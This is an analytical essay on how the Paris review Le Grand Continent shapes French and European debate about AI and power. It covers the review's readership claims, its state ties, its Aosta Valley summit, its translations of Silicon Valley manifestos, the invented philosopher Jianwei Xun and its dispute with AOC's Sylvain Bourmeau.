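# Le Grand Continent's influence on French and European debate about AI power

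## The review, its readers and its access to power

Le Grand Continent is a Paris-based online review of geopolitics, law and ideas. It launched in 2019 and publishes in French, Spanish, Italian, German and Polish. Its readers include officials, diplomats, company executives and academics, many of whom also write for it. Since 2025 it has become one of the places where Europeans argue about who controls artificial intelligence. Its editors have translated political texts by Silicon Valley thinkers, and ministers, campaigners and company leaders have argued their own positions on AI in the review.

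Most of the public evidence for the review's influence concerns who reads it, and a publication can have powerful readers without changing anything they do. The people who run the review and the people who attack it both assume that it has influence, and they may well be right.

### From a student newsletter to a review

Gilles Gressani, Mathéo Malik and Pierre Ramond founded the Groupe d'études géopolitiques (GEG), the think tank behind the review, in April 2017. They were students at the École normale supérieure, the Paris school that has trained much of France's academic elite. The think tank started with a weekly newsletter, and the review followed two years later. Gressani directs the review and is president of the think tank. *Sans autre forme de procès…*, the review's early 2026 reply to a critic, also names Ramona Bloj as a co-founder. She is an editor-in-chief, runs the review's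 development and did not study at the École.

Besides the website, the GEG publishes three academic journals, on law, on energy and the environment, and on European elections. The review also publishes printed volumes with Gallimard, one of France's leading literary publishers. The first, *Politiques de l'interrègne*, appeared in March 2022 and by the GEG's account led non-fiction sales for several weeks. *Fractures de la guerre étendue* followed in 2023, and *L'Empire de l'ombre*, which includes manifestos from Silicon Valley, in spring 2025. On Tuesdays the review holds debates at the École normale supérieure, which are open to anyone and streamed live, with transcripts afterwards. It now also has a numbered Sunday series, *Le Grand Continent Dimanche*, whose third issue included Philipp Kender's eleven-page *À la recherche du père caché de l'Europe* (2026).

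The grandest of these formats, a yearly summit in the Aosta Valley in the Italian Alps, has also drawn the most suspicion.

### Reach, citation and adoption

"Influence" covers three different things here, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Reach is the weakest form of influence. It means that people read a text or that its author attends a meeting. Audited traffic, subscriber numbers and attendance lists would establish it. Citation means that other people name the text in a newspaper, a parliamentary report or a speech. Anyone can count citations, as long as they count a minister's speech separately from a social media post. Adoption means that a text's idea or wording enters a decision, a law or an official position.

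Adoption is by far the hardest to prove, because resemblance is not enough. Many people in Paris and Brussels call for technological sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to use and govern key technologies without depending on foreign companies or governments. A minister who uses the phrase could have picked it up from any of them. A convincing case would need to show that the review published the idea first, in wording distinctive enough to trace. Ideally, it would also include a draft or testimony from someone who was there.

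A wide readership does not amount to even limited adoption of a review's ideas. A review with two thousand readers, all in the relevant ministries, could change more laws than one with two million readers.

### Counting the readers

The fullest figures are in the *Rapport d'activité 2022* of the Groupe d'études géopolitiques (GEG). The GEG claims that people read its publications more than 12.5 million times in 2022, three-quarters of them in Europe. It also claims over 15,000 media citations, 800,000 people reached through events, and a network that includes 33 heads of state or of international organisations and 17 Nobel laureates.

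These figures cover the whole think tank, including its journals. According to the GEG, four studies from the first week of the war in Ukraine each passed a million unique visits. If a visit counts as a read, those four texts account for about a third of the year's total, and 2022 was hardly a normal year for a geopolitics review. The 15,000 citations are undated but are probably a running total since 2017, because the same list includes 1,300 newsletters, which would be three or four a day if they were all from 2022. The roughly 450 events drew 800,000 people, or nearly 1,800 each, which is more than the 1,500 or so who came to hear the philosopher Bruno Latour at a showpiece day at the Sorbonne in May 2022. Most of the 800,000 must have been watching online.

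The figure of 33 leaders is harder still to interpret, because the GEG does not separate those who wrote something from those who gave an interview or came to speak. Its list of people who "marked the year" includes Emmanuel Macron, NATO's then secretary general Jens Stoltenberg and Microsoft's president Brad Smith.

Gressani's curricula vitae contain two more sets of figures. In 2021 he credited the review with more than 1,500 authors and 10 million page views, and in 2023 with more than 1,300 "signatures" and 30 million page views. A running total of contributors cannot fall, so he must have changed what he was counting or corrected an earlier figure. The page views are more consistent, since the GEG's own total of 25 million falls between the two and the growth roughly fits the 12.5 million reads it claims for 2022. All of these figures come from the same few people, and nobody outside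 has audited them.

Two endorsements quoted in the CVs, from the Élysée (the French presidency) and The Guardian, look independent but seem to go back to a single event, an interview that Macron gave the review in November 2020. Both CVs quote the Élysée as calling the review one "of reference" for strategic, political and intellectual debate on a continental scale. The annual report of the Groupe d'études géopolitiques credits nearly identical words to the foreign ministry, and applies them to the think tank. One link in the CVs goes to the presidency's page for the interview. Another, attached to the phrase "leading think tank" from The Guardian, goes to that newspaper's story about the same interview.

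All this is history, and the AI debate belongs to 2025 and 2026. For that period the editors speak of "several hundred thousand" readers, without saying how they arrived at it. Similarweb (2026), a company that estimates web traffic from outside, ranked the site 28,907th in the world for January 2026. On its estimates the average visit lasted one minute and 49 seconds and took in 1.93 pages, and about 61% of visits ended after a single page. That is compatible with several hundred thousand readers, but it says something about what "reader" means. Nobody gets through a long interview or an annotated manifesto in under two minutes. (People who buy the printed volumes or read the newsletter in their inbox fall outside the estimate, and they may be the more attentive ones.)

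The number of paying subscribers would be better evidence than any of this. The editors base their claim to independence on subscriptions but give no figure in the reply where they make that claim.

Politico named Gressani among the forty most influential people in Paris, and Les Échos and France Culture included him in lists of their own. Such lists are decent evidence that journalists think he matters, but the journalists who compile them are mostly recording a reputation.

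### Ties to the French state

The evidence of the review's access to power is much firmer. Macron gave it an interview in November 2020, when it was about a year and a half old. The Élysée published the interview on its own site, and foreign newspapers reported his call for European autonomy from the United States and China. Few publications of that age get anything comparable. But the interview carried the president's ideas to the review's readers, so it isn't evidence that the review influenced him. His choice of venue shows only whom he wanted to reach.

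José Manuel Albares, Spain's foreign minister, launched the review's Spanish edition in Madrid in June 2022. At the launch, he discussed his own article on NATO's strategy, which the review had published shortly before a NATO summit.

In his committee work, by contrast, Gressani was supplying ideas. Before France held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2022, the government picked him as one of twelve people to think about it. According to the GEG, he interviewed more than thirty people from over twenty European countries. He wrote a chapter on relations between France and Italy and a survey of how other Europeans saw the coming presidency, and the state's publishing house printed the group's report. In 2023 he joined another group of twelve, made up of French and German experts working on reform of the EU's institutions.

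This is about as close to adoption as the review's leadership comes in these years, but it falls short because a committee's report is advice, which governments often ignore. Showing adoption would require finding a sentence or a proposal of his in what the French presidency then did. The subject was also Europe at large, and this was several years before the review took up the politics of AI.

Gressani also ran a monthly seminar with the foreign ministry's policy planning staff from 2019 to 2022 and another seminar at the National Assembly until 2021. From 2023 he led a quarterly one at the Senate, which the Senate's president attended. These seminars gave the review an unusually good kind of reach, because the audience was small, the same people came back, and their jobs involved drafting documents.

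In 2022 the GEG also named a set of "strategic" partners. They included the foreign ministry, the armed forces ministry's directorate for international relations and strategy, the national audit court and the Institut français, which promotes French culture abroad. The GEG listed no sums or terms, so a partner might have provided funding, co-hosted events or only supplied a venue.

Company executives and officials were already publishing together in the GEG's law journal when technology executives began to argue about AI in the review itself. The journal's winter 2022 issue, on European power, included contributions from Didier Reynders, then the EU's justice commissioner, and Microsoft's Brad Smith.

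### The summit in the Aosta Valley

The summit grew out of a literary prize. In December 2022 a jury met in the Mont Blanc massif to choose a European novel, and the GEG announced the winner at 3,466 metres. The prize, which the GEG values at 100,000 euros, pays for translation into the review's main languages. The partners included the regional government, the town of Courmayeur and the companies that run the Mont Blanc tunnel and the local cable car.

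A full political gathering followed a year later. That first edition included a panel on the economic and social effects of AI, according to notes in Nos Alpes' *le grand continent summit annotations jour 2* (2023). Nos Alpes counted at least 130 people at what appears to have been the 2024 edition, and the organisers announced around 180 for 2025.

The 2025 summit ran from 3 to 5 December under the patronage of the presidents of France and Italy. Grand Continent (2025) said on its website that heads of government and of EU institutions, business executives, academics, writers and astronauts would attend. They were to spend two days at the Grand Hotel Billia and a third on the Petit Cervin, at 3,883 metres. The day before the summit, the Université de la Vallée d’Aoste (2025) hosted an opening colloquium in Aosta, where constitutional lawyers discussed the place of regions in Europe. Gressani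 had joined the university's board in 2021.

The best description of the guests comes from a hostile essay, *Le Grand Continent, ou la géopolitique mondaine des petits Machiavel*, in the Substack newsletter Le temps des salauds. The essay has no byline, but the writer and publisher Hugues Jallon probably wrote it, since the review's editors complain in their reply about blog posts that Jallon had aimed at them. According to the essay, the guests included Croatia's prime minister, Spain's foreign minister, Estonia's defence minister, a former French prime minister and an adviser to Volodymyr Zelensky on the arms industry. The novelist Emmanuel Carrère also attended, as did Giuliano da Empoli, the writer and former political adviser who introduced *L'Empire de l'ombre*.

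On AI, the essayist records only that its "challenges" were among the subjects that took up most of the sessions, along with Ukraine, the United States and the arms industry. The review therefore reached ministers, who spent part of two days at a hotel where AI was on the agenda. But the essay doesn't report who argued what, so it isn't evidence that anyone changed their mind.

The gathering has continued. In June 2026 the regional government approved a measure on it, according to Valledaostaglocal.it's *Sommets, bilanci e francoprovenzale* (2026). In late November the same local news site announced the fourth edition, with European commissioners, heads of government and ministers on the programme (*Sommet Grand Continent 2026*, 2026).

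### Who pays, and for what

The essay in Le temps des salauds complains that the summit is closed, and that outsiders could not find out who "we" were in its 2025 slogan, "what we want". It also objects to the summit's funding. The partners, whom the essayist takes to be the funders, included the insurer Axa, the hydrogen investor Hy24, the water and waste company Veolia, the stock exchange operator Euronext and the missile maker MBDA. The essayist concludes that closeness to power has produced a geopolitics that is well read but spineless, and adds that Gaza and the future of the global South barely featured at the summit.

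The essayist is largely right on the first point. The organisers state that only members could see the programme and the list of participants before the event. The review published some of the conversations afterwards, as the essayist acknowledges, and its Tuesday debates in Paris are open to all. The restrictions apply to the summit and not to everything the review does, but the summit is the event that prime ministers attend.

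The point about money is weaker as it stands. Partnership shows a shared interest in being present, but the essay gives no instance of a partner changing what the editors published or whom they invited. The closest it comes is that the arms industry was on the agenda while a missile maker was among the sponsors. It is hard to imagine a European security meeting leaving that subject out in December 2025, with the war in Ukraine unresolved. None of the five companies is an AI laboratory, though the essayist names them as examples and there were other partners.

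The editors made a general statement about their independence in reply to a different critic, Sylvain Bourmeau of the online daily AOC, during a dispute over the Silicon Valley texts. They write that the review has grown without a major patron, subsidies or advertising, and exists only because readers choose to subscribe. That can be true even though Axa and MBDA were partners, because the statement concerns the review, while the two lists of partners belong to the think tank in 2022 and the summit in 2025.

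The separation is thin, however. The GEG publishes the review, and Gressani heads both. The organisers describe the summit on its website as "initiated and operated by Grand Continent", which is the name of the review, not the think tank. Partnerships have also sometimes covered the review's own content. From February 2022 the review ran a series of texts and interviews with the Institut français, a state body, on the themes of France's EU presidency. Such a partnership need not involve a subsidy, and the editors may have been free to print what they liked. Separate accounts for the review, the think tank and the summit would show whether the sponsors' money pays for any of the editors' time.

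## The translated texts of Silicon Valley's political thinkers

Giuliano da Empoli's *L'Empire de l'ombre*, subtitled "war and land in the age of AI", includes four American political manifestos. The 280-page collection is the review's fourth printed volume and went on sale in French bookshops in April 2025.

The influence of translations is easier to trace than that of opinion essays, because other writers may quote the manifestos in the review's French translation or borrow the editors' term for the people behind them, "techno-Caesarism". The term refers to the alliance of technology company leaders with strongman politics, above all around Donald Trump.

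### Four manifestos and their neighbours

The manifestos are by the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel, OpenAI head Sam Altman, and the blogger Curtis Yarvin. Yarvin is behind neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement whose followers want states run like companies under a single ruler.

Much of the rest comes from people who would disagree with them. The economist Daron Acemoglu contributed an essay titled "The future of AI depends on our choices". Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, wrote about Silicon Valley's "permanent coup d'état", and Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, wrote about reform. Vladislav Surkov, for years Vladimir Putin's ideologue and the model for the central character of da Empoli's best-known novel, also appears, as does Svetlana Tikhanovskaya, the exiled leader of the Belarusian opposition.

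Two of the four manifestos, Yarvin's from 2007 and Thiel's from 2009, have little to do with AI and are about who should hold power. Yarvin attributes political conflict to confusion over who controls what. He proposes to work out who really holds power, write it down and treat it like shares in a company. Boussac summarises Yarvin's wider theory in *Cartographie des cyber-réacs*, a review for the online journal La Vie des idées. People would consent by contract to live under a company-state, once someone had abolished what Yarvin calls the "Cathedral": the journalists, academics and civil servants who, he thinks, defend liberal democracy out of self-interest. Thiel's essay contains his much-quoted statement that he no longer believes freedom and democracy are compatible. He looks for a way out of politics through technology, in cyberspace, outer space and settlements at sea.

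In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen argues that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he counts those deaths as a form of murder. On that view, regulators should not set the pace of AI development. Boussac reads both Andreessen and Thiel as advocates of a moral revival of the West through innovation and the creative geniuses responsible for it. The three Silicon Valley thinkers all believe that founders and engineers have earned the right to decide, and that voters and officials mostly get in their way.

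The editors put the manifestos in a section headed "Archives of the techno-Caesarist elites", so including Altman amounted to claiming that he is one of those elites. He fits the label less well than the others. He has courted Trump's administration, but unlike Yarvin he has not called for an end to democracy.

Da Empoli states his view most clearly in the summary he signed for the volume. He writes that while the public watches Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping, new elites, from the Kremlin's ideologues to the "techno-Caesarists" of Silicon Valley, are trying to build empires. Their supporters present the project as inevitable. Yet they attack Europe so relentlessly that they must see it as an obstacle, and he concludes that Europeans have more power than they imagine. He believes resistance begins with knowledge, so he offers the book as a handbook for anyone who refuses "happy vassalisation",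 a comfortable political subordination to the United States.

That inference is weaker than it sounds. Politicians also attack things that they merely dislike, or that make a convenient target at home.

His introduction seems gloomier, judging by the hostile summary in Le temps des salauds. Da Empoli announces the irreversible end of an era and the start of a war waged by the big platforms, and he fears that AI will strengthen the "chaos machine" of social media until it destroys the foundations of liberal democracy. In response, he invokes humanism, European sovereignty and a European art of living. Le temps des salauds doubts that such phrases will trouble the oligarchs. The doubt is reasonable, and it also applies to the review's influence, because even a minister who agreed with the whole introduction would find no measure in it to adopt.

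The review's audience is also hard to separate from da Empoli's. His essay on the new world disorder, *The Hour of the Predator*, sold 200,000 copies in France in its first two months, according to Liberties' *Europe's New Court Intellectual* (2026). A French reader who worries about the lords of Silicon Valley could easily have got that concern from the book. Some journalists fail to distinguish between da Empoli and the review. Peduzzi (2026), in *L'AI è una grande partita di potere*, an interview for the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, introduced da Empoli as the review's director, a post that Gilles Gressani holds.

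### Sepia pages and line-by-line commentary

In their 2026 reply to their critic Sylvain Bourmeau, the editors say that the website separates "doctrine pieces", programmatic texts such as those by democratic decision-makers, from "archives and speeches", documents offered for study. Sepia pages mark the difference. Neoreactionary authors also get a "glitch", a graphic effect like the distortion on a faulty screen. In the printed volume, a short text before the manifestos describes them as materials to study in order to work out a response.

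This design helps only readers who know the code. The commentary is more helpful, and the editors have drawn on a range of people for it. On Thiel, for instance, they name the Irish sociologist Kieran Keohane and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who writes on the ethics of AI.

On 18 April 2026 Palantir, the data-analysis company that Thiel co-founded and Alex Karp runs, posted 22 theses on X as a summary of Karp's book *The Technological Republic*. Two days later, *Le manifeste de Palantir pour la domination* (Miranda and Gressani, 2026) provided a full French translation with a comment after each thesis. Arnaud Miranda is a political theorist and the review's main specialist on neoreaction.

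They begin with Palantir's business. They argue that Karp sounds moderate beside Thiel and Yarvin because he talks of a republic and proposes no open break with the constitution, but in their view his project would turn the state into a subsidiary of its own digital infrastructure. They describe a sales method known as "land and expand". Palantir wins a small contract (for one pound, in the case of Britain's health service during the pandemic), places its engineers inside the agency and arranges the agency's data in a proprietary structure, by which point the client cannot get out.

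In its twelfth thesis, Palantir declares that the atomic age is ending and that a new era of deterrence, built on AI, is about to begin. Miranda and Gressani point out that this forecast is also a sales pitch, since Palantir wants to supply the infrastructure for that new order. Palantir also claims that the only open question about AI weapons is who will build them and why. The commentators reply that this wording rules out a democratic debate in advance by associating anyone who wants one with the enemy.

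Other comments set the company's record against its words:

- Palantir wants Silicon Valley to help fight violent crime. The commentators recall its contract with New Orleans from 2012 to 2018, a test bed for predictive policing that the city council knew nothing about.
- Palantir deplores the exposure of public figures' private lives. The commentators point to ImmigrationOS, its system for tracking people whom the United States wants to deport, which combines passport files, tax data, licence-plate readings and phone data.
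- Palantir wants Germany to undo its post-war disarmament. The commentators mention its Frankfurt office and its 2024 partnership with the German armed forces.

This is useful, and readers can check most of it. The interpretive comments are less reliable. In the eleventh thesis, Palantir says the defeat of an enemy is a moment to pause, not rejoice. The commentators label this a call to murder one's enemies, which is close to the opposite of its meaning. They also count Karp among the "PayPal mafia", the group that built the payments company, though he never worked there.

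Part of the trouble lies in a premise that they take from the philosopher Leo Strauss. They assume that Karp keeps democratic language on the surface and reserves his real meaning for those who can read beneath it. He may well do so. But once a reader accepts the premise, nothing Karp writes can count in his favour. (Two days is also not long for 22 comments with footnotes.)

### The interview with Curtis Yarvin

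The editors treated Yarvin differently when they interviewed him in person. He spent more than three hours at the review's office in the Latin Quarter, and *Curtis Yarvin* (Gressani and Malik, 2025), the first of three instalments, appeared on 5 April 2025. The editors called him the "organic intellectual" of Trump's counter-revolution. They wanted to know why the moment had come and how he explained his influence on the new administration, including on Vice President J. D. Vance, whom he says he has met several times.

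Yarvin, starting from Aristotle, answers that democracy, oligarchy and monarchy are forces present in every state, and that the American constitution does not settle which is strongest. He uses "oligarchy" for what others call meritocracy, civil society or institutions, and "monarchy" for energy that comes from a single point. His example of monarchy is Elon Musk, not Charles III. He argues that the United States becomes a monarchy in practice every 75 or 80 years, as it did under Washington, Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt, and that today's "deep state" is Roosevelt's personal rule without the king. He says the pandemic ended the left's long dominance and created the opening for Trump.

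The interview with Yarvin has an introduction but no accompanying commentary. When he says that the pandemic began because someone in China dropped a test tube, the interviewers ask him to elaborate. Their open questions draw out a fuller account of his thinking than an argument would have, but they leave readers to check his claims. The separation between doctrine pieces and archives does not help either, because the editors filed the conversation under a third heading, "interviews". More than five weeks later, on 13 May, they held a public debate on Covid conspiracy theories at the École normale supérieure, partly to put his claims in context. Critics have since charged that publishing such authors legitimises them.

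The interview was also good publicity for the review, which announced in the introduction that Yarvin's manifesto would appear in the printed volume on 17 April and linked to its shop.

### The philosopher who did not exist

The first essay after da Empoli's introduction is about "hypnocracy", or rule through fantasies. It is credited to Jianwei Xun, an invented philosopher supposedly from Hong Kong, although La Nación (2025) reported that people had taken him for a Korean. In a hypnocracy, leaders and platforms flood people with competing stories until they live in something like a trance, and control no longer depends on persuading them of any one story.

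The idea had admirers before people knew where it came from. Language Log's *Jianwei Xun* recounts that a speaker at a round table on AI and democracy in Cannes on 14 February 2025 presented it as a new form of manipulation. Jianwei Xun was a name used by Andrea Colamedici, an Italian philosopher and co-founder of the publishing house Tlon, who had produced the text in dialogue with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT.

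Language Log credits Sabina Minardi, of the Italian magazine L'Espresso, with exposing Xun. Le Grand Continent's editors write in *Vivons-nous à l'ère de l'hypnocratie ?* (2025) that they revealed his identity on 4 April, in an interview in which "Xun" described himself as a "device". In their 2026 reply, they claim only to have revealed it in France. The accounts are compatible if Minardi broke the story in Italy and the review told French readers.

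The book went on sale thirteen days after that interview, with the essay on pages 23 to 42. It was probably too late to change the printed text, and the editors deserve some credit for disclosing the truth before publication. In June they announced a public evening on the affair with "Xun" and the Italian writer Roberto Saviano, followed by a panel that included the sociologist Gisèle Sapiro and the philosopher Gloria Origgi. In the announcement they asked whether the absence of a human author made the hypothesis even more accurate. It is hard to see why it would, since a hoax of this kind shows that people will accept a text without checking who wrote it, and they could have accepted a false theory just as easily.

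The episode is awkward for the review because its editors describe the essay as a doctrine piece. They insist they never put Yarvin or Thiel in that category, yet they included an author whom an Italian publisher had made up using two chatbots.

The affair is weak evidence of Le Grand Continent's influence, because the review was one of several channels through which Colamedici's book reached readers. The others were the book's publishers and newspapers in several countries. In France, Philosophie magazine bought the rights, as Lacroix (2025) reported that May in *L'IA est un outil d'une puissance extraordinaire pour construire des concepts*.

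### *Les Lumières sombres*

The greatest public success to come out of this work is Miranda's *Les Lumières sombres* ("The Dark Enlightenment"), a 176-page book that Gallimard published with the review. Miranda describes neoreaction as a digital counterculture of blogs, forums and memes. He finds five principles in it: natural hierarchies among people, a dark view of human nature, hatred of democracy, a right to secede from the state, and optimism about technology.

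European Review of Books' *Les Lumières sombres* reports that the book drew "a lot of attention" in Paris, with copies piled high in every bookshop and radio and television stations competing to interview an author not yet thirty. The claim about every bookshop is surely an exaggeration, and there are no sales figures to check it against. Still, few young political theorists get this much attention for a book classifying American bloggers.

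Boussac is more reserved. She calls the book a perfect introduction but doubts that anyone yet knows how far these ideas have spread beyond narrow circles. She would like studies of who reads them and how those readers use them. She also finds Miranda's categories too neat, since historians of the American right have recently stressed how much its factions overlap.

Miranda, an outsider to the review writing in a serious journal, credits it with working for several years to translate, decode and publicise the founding texts of neoreaction, and she cites *L'Empire de l'ombre* by name. She does not say how well this work succeeded. She finds that in France the ideas have circulated only in a few outlets, such as the blog of a collective called RAGE Culture and the publishing house of the far-right writer Julien Rochedy, which sells a printed translation of Yarvin. She sees no real uptake in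 the political parties. The review may still have made neoreaction familiar to French readers as something to fear.

The book's success is limited evidence of the review's influence, because the book is the review's own product. Miranda writes for Le Grand Continent, co-signs commentaries with its director and published the book under the review's name. Stacks of copies in bookshops are still good evidence of reach.

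### Citations, and the fate of a word

There is much less evidence that other people use the translations. Even Boussac, who praises the review for translating Thiel and Andreessen, refers to both manifestos by their English titles and dates. Specialists can read the originals, so the French versions probably matter most to readers who would never have looked for the English texts, and those readers rarely cite what they read.

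The library of the French defence ministry has two catalogue records for da Empoli's volume, one of which still lists Jianwei Xun as an author. The catalogue also includes an issue of Philosophie magazine, and acquiring a Gallimard book on geopolitics is routine for such a library. The records show that officials can borrow the book, but not that anyone has used it in a memo. Astrid, an Italian policy foundation, hosts a copy of the Palantir commentary on its website, which makes the text available to Italian policy specialists. This is weaker evidence of influence than a citation, because Astrid can repost the text without engaging with its argument.

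The editors tried to get the term "techno-Caesarism" into circulation. Two days before the book came out, they held a public debate whose first question was whether the techno-Caesarists had already won. Le Grand Continent's *Avant-première de l'Empire de l'ombre* (2025) announced speakers including Sylvie Kauffmann, a columnist at Le Monde; Pierre Haski, who covers geopolitics for the radio station France Inter; and Laurence Nardon, who runs the United States programme at the French Institute of International Relations. Any of them could have brought the term to a wide audience by using it in their own columns.

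Outsiders use the term "techno-Caesarist", but so far mostly when discussing the review. *Le temps des salauds* refers to "techno-Caesarist" utopias, in quotation marks, when describing the contents of *L'Empire de l'ombre*. Boussac and the notice in the European Review of Books both discuss the people the term is meant to describe, but use "neoreactionary" instead, a name neoreactionaries chose for themselves. Boussac recalls that when Thiel spoke at the Institut de France in January 2026, commentators called his speech "hallucinatory" and "technofascist".

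## The dispute over whether publishing these texts gave them legitimacy

Sylvain Bourmeau, who directs the online daily AOC, thinks that the translations and the Yarvin interview helped the people they were supposed to expose. Le Grand Continent holds that nobody can resist an ideology without reading it. Bourmeau's criticism assumes that the review has enough influence to make Yarvin, an anti-democratic blogger, respectable in France.

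### From a seminar to a registered letter

The dispute became public after the review's Covid debate of 13 May 2025, whose panel included the director of the École normale supérieure and the president of France's Covid-19 scientific council. On 26 May AOC published a lightly edited transcript of one panellist's talk. According to le Grand Continent, AOC's introduction attacked the hosts without saying where the talk had taken place. AOC asked whether interviewing Yarvin was really a way of taking apart his conspiracy theory. It added that the review had already given Thiel and Andreessen the floor "without distance or context".

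If that account is right, AOC behaved badly, because the talk was part of the context it accused the review of withholding. But people who had read the interview in April got that context late.

By the editors' count, Bourmeau then wrote nearly forty hostile posts about the review in six months. On 30 January 2026 he published an article of more than 8,500 words in AOC and called it an "intellectual investigation". Its central claim was "ils font l'extrême droite", roughly "they are making the far right". The editors answered with a 14-page reply. Their lawyers also sent AOC a registered letter contesting 45 passages under the right of reply, which in French law lets people named in a publication answer in its pages.

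Bourmeau's charges below come from passages the editors quote in that reply. As his opponents, they had every reason to choose the rude and careless ones, so his full case may be better than it looks here.

Bourmeau does insult the editors. He calls them "geeks" and overgrown teenagers, and jokes about godfathers and Ferrero Rocher at the expense of a team that is partly Italian. The editors also catch him in several mistakes. For example, he wrote that Matteo Renzi founded a school of politics in Rome, when the founder was Enrico Letta. These mistakes reflect poorly on his care as a reporter, but they have no bearing on how the review presents Peter Thiel.

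At least one of the corrections supports the criticism it was meant to rebut. Bourmeau had complained that the review's obituary of Jean-Marie Le Pen wrongly credited him with a plan to unite the whole French right, when he had only tried to unite the far right. The editors answer that they published "precisely the opposite", but the sentence they quote from the obituary presents the union of the far right as a preliminary to a wider union and a new right-wing bloc. That is what Bourmeau said they had written. Some of the complaints about the 45 contested passages may therefore be wrong.

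The two sides have also argued about why they never debated. Bourmeau wrote that Gressani had systematically refused invitations from radio and press journalists. The editors say Gressani received only one invitation, from a programme on the public radio station France Culture. They say he declined it because the station is a partner of the review, Bourmeau works there as a producer, and Bourmeau's attacks had been too one-sided for a balanced debate. Bourmeau's job at the station is a reasonable concern, but the partnership is an odd reason to decline, since it gave the review its own connection to the station. The editors do not mention proposing another venue.

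### How the texts appear on the page

Bourmeau says the review publishes neoreactionary texts without enough distance and puts them "on the same level" as texts by democratic leaders. He also mocks the sepia pages, which he sees as a way of giving the texts legitimacy.

The editors reply that their categories and page design already mark the difference, that Bourmeau never mentions the "glitch", and that the printed volume puts the manifestos in a labelled dossier. They regard their readers as adults who do not need to be protected.

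On the volume, the editors are right about the main fact. Bourmeau claimed that it offered no context apart from da Empoli's introduction, and the introduction to the dossier is enough to refute that. He was closer to the truth about the authors. He described them as sometimes researchers but more often entrepreneurs, bloggers, investors and advisers to princes, which the editors call misleading, citing the economist Daron Acemoglu. Da Empoli's volume contains fifteen texts, counting the introduction and the postface. Five are by Yarvin, Andreessen, Altman, Thiel and Vladislav Surkov, the former Kremlin ideologue. Only Acemoglu and Lorenzo Castellani, a historian of political institutions, are clearly university researchers. (Most of the others are politicians and writers, so "more often" is fair as a comparison with researchers but not as a description of the whole book.)

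Surkov's essay is a problem for the editors' defence. It comes before the manifestos, between essays by Marietje Schaake and the Belarusian opposition leader Svetlana Tikhanovskaya. It can hardly count as part of a dossier of Silicon Valley manifestos, so the dossier's warning label doesn't cover it. Tikhanovskaya's essay, on the limits of every tyranny, is presumably there to answer his, and some readers will find that more useful than a label. But the arrangement still places an ideologue of autocracy beside a democratic leader, which is roughly what Bourmeau objects to.

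The defence is weakest for the Yarvin interview, which set off the quarrel. The editors write that they systematically discuss neoreactionary texts critically, but they published this one without commentary and outside the archive category. Their statement is true of the interview only if a debate held the following month counts as critical discussion.

Some of what the editors have published since makes their position clear. In *L'hérésie américaine* (2026), Paolo Benanti explains why he considers Thiel's religion a heresy and not Christianity. Benanti is a Franciscan who advises the pope on AI, and the editors had defended his comments on Thiel in their reply. Bourmeau's article, published six weeks before the essay, should not be credited with prompting it, because Benanti was already commenting on Thiel for the review and the editors deny that the criticism has changed anything they publish.

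### The Italian commentators and the social sciences

Bourmeau also objected to some of the people who provided the context, writing that the review had entrusted Thiel to intellectuals who move in Italy's "neofascist nebula". According to le Grand Continent, he meant Castellani and the legal scholar Andrea Venanzoni in particular, and described them as activists of the new Italian right or even neofascists.

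The editors defend both men by citing their credentials. Castellani teaches at LUISS, a university in Rome, and Le Monde quotes him as a specialist on the Italian right. Venanzoni's doctoral thesis on the digital state received the top mark, and he contributes to centrist and liberal newspapers. They even mention that his supervisor, a constitutional lawyer, publishes with Feltrinelli, historically a left-wing house. They also point out that Bourmeau passed over Keohane's comments on Thiel.

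This evidence doesn't establish what the two men believe. A person of any politics can write a good thesis, and a supervisor's choice of publisher is not evidence of a student's views. But the burden of proof is on Bourmeau, because "neofascist" is a serious accusation to make against a named academic. The quoted passages contain no statement by either man that would justify it. The editors may have quoted selectively here too, but they would have had to address such a statement if Bourmeau had produced one.

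A more useful question is whether the commentary on Thiel is good. A commentator on the right could write excellent notes on him, but it would help readers to know the commentator's politics. The editors resist this, and call it intolerable that a researcher's affiliation should seem to matter more than the relevance of the work.

The fourth charge is that the review neglects social science. One of the article's subheadings refers to a "refusal of the social sciences", and Bourmeau writes that the review's writers talk about great men and great speeches as if decades of research did not exist. The editors answer that they have published more than 1,000 academics from over forty countries, including many sociologists. They add that Bourmeau mostly picked on young researchers without permanent posts and spared the established professors.

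The review has published a thousand academics, which disproves "refusal" but doesn't answer Bourmeau's complaint about great men. Those academics wrote on every subject from the Vatican to energy, so their number doesn't show how the review covers Silicon Valley. On that subject it has mostly published manifestos, interviews with thinkers and close readings of both, which are the methods of intellectual history. A sociologist would want to know who funds these people, who reads them and which officials take their calls.

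### Whether Yarvin and Thiel matter

The argument about layout stems from a disagreement about why anyone should read these authors. The editors say that neoreactionary thinkers play a real and visible part in defining Trump's project, so those who want to resist it have to study them. They count only three uses of the name "Trump" in the article and accuse Bourmeau of treating the review as the danger and Washington as a detail. They write that it would be absurd to blame Le Grand Continent for Trump creating his Board of Peace.

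Bourmeau's charge is about Yarvin's standing in France. He does not blame the review for events in Washington in any of the quoted passages, and it would be absurd to do so. When a review that ministers read treats a blogger as someone an informed person must know, his status rises, even among readers who detest him. Careful labelling does not prevent that. The editors come close to conceding that they made Yarvin more prominent when they remark, as a jibe, that Bourmeau discovered him because of them. They are also proud of having made these authors intelligible to the French public, and they cannot easily claim that achievement while denying this effect.

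The editors quote one of the three mentions of Trump only in a footnote, though it deserves more attention. In it, Bourmeau wrote that it is hard to know what Trump knows of this ideology. This uncertainty matters more for Yarvin than for Thiel. Yarvin's importance depends almost entirely on whether his ideas have reached people in power, while Thiel, as the co-founder of Palantir, would be worth studying even if nobody had ever read his essays.

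Miranda considers neoreaction the ideological matrix of Trump's second term. Boussac, in her account of his book, says only that it "perhaps" is. Given Yarvin's meetings with the vice president, that possibility is enough to justify publishing him, but not presenting him as the organic intellectual of a counter-revolution, as the editors did.

### Da Empoli's picture of the threat

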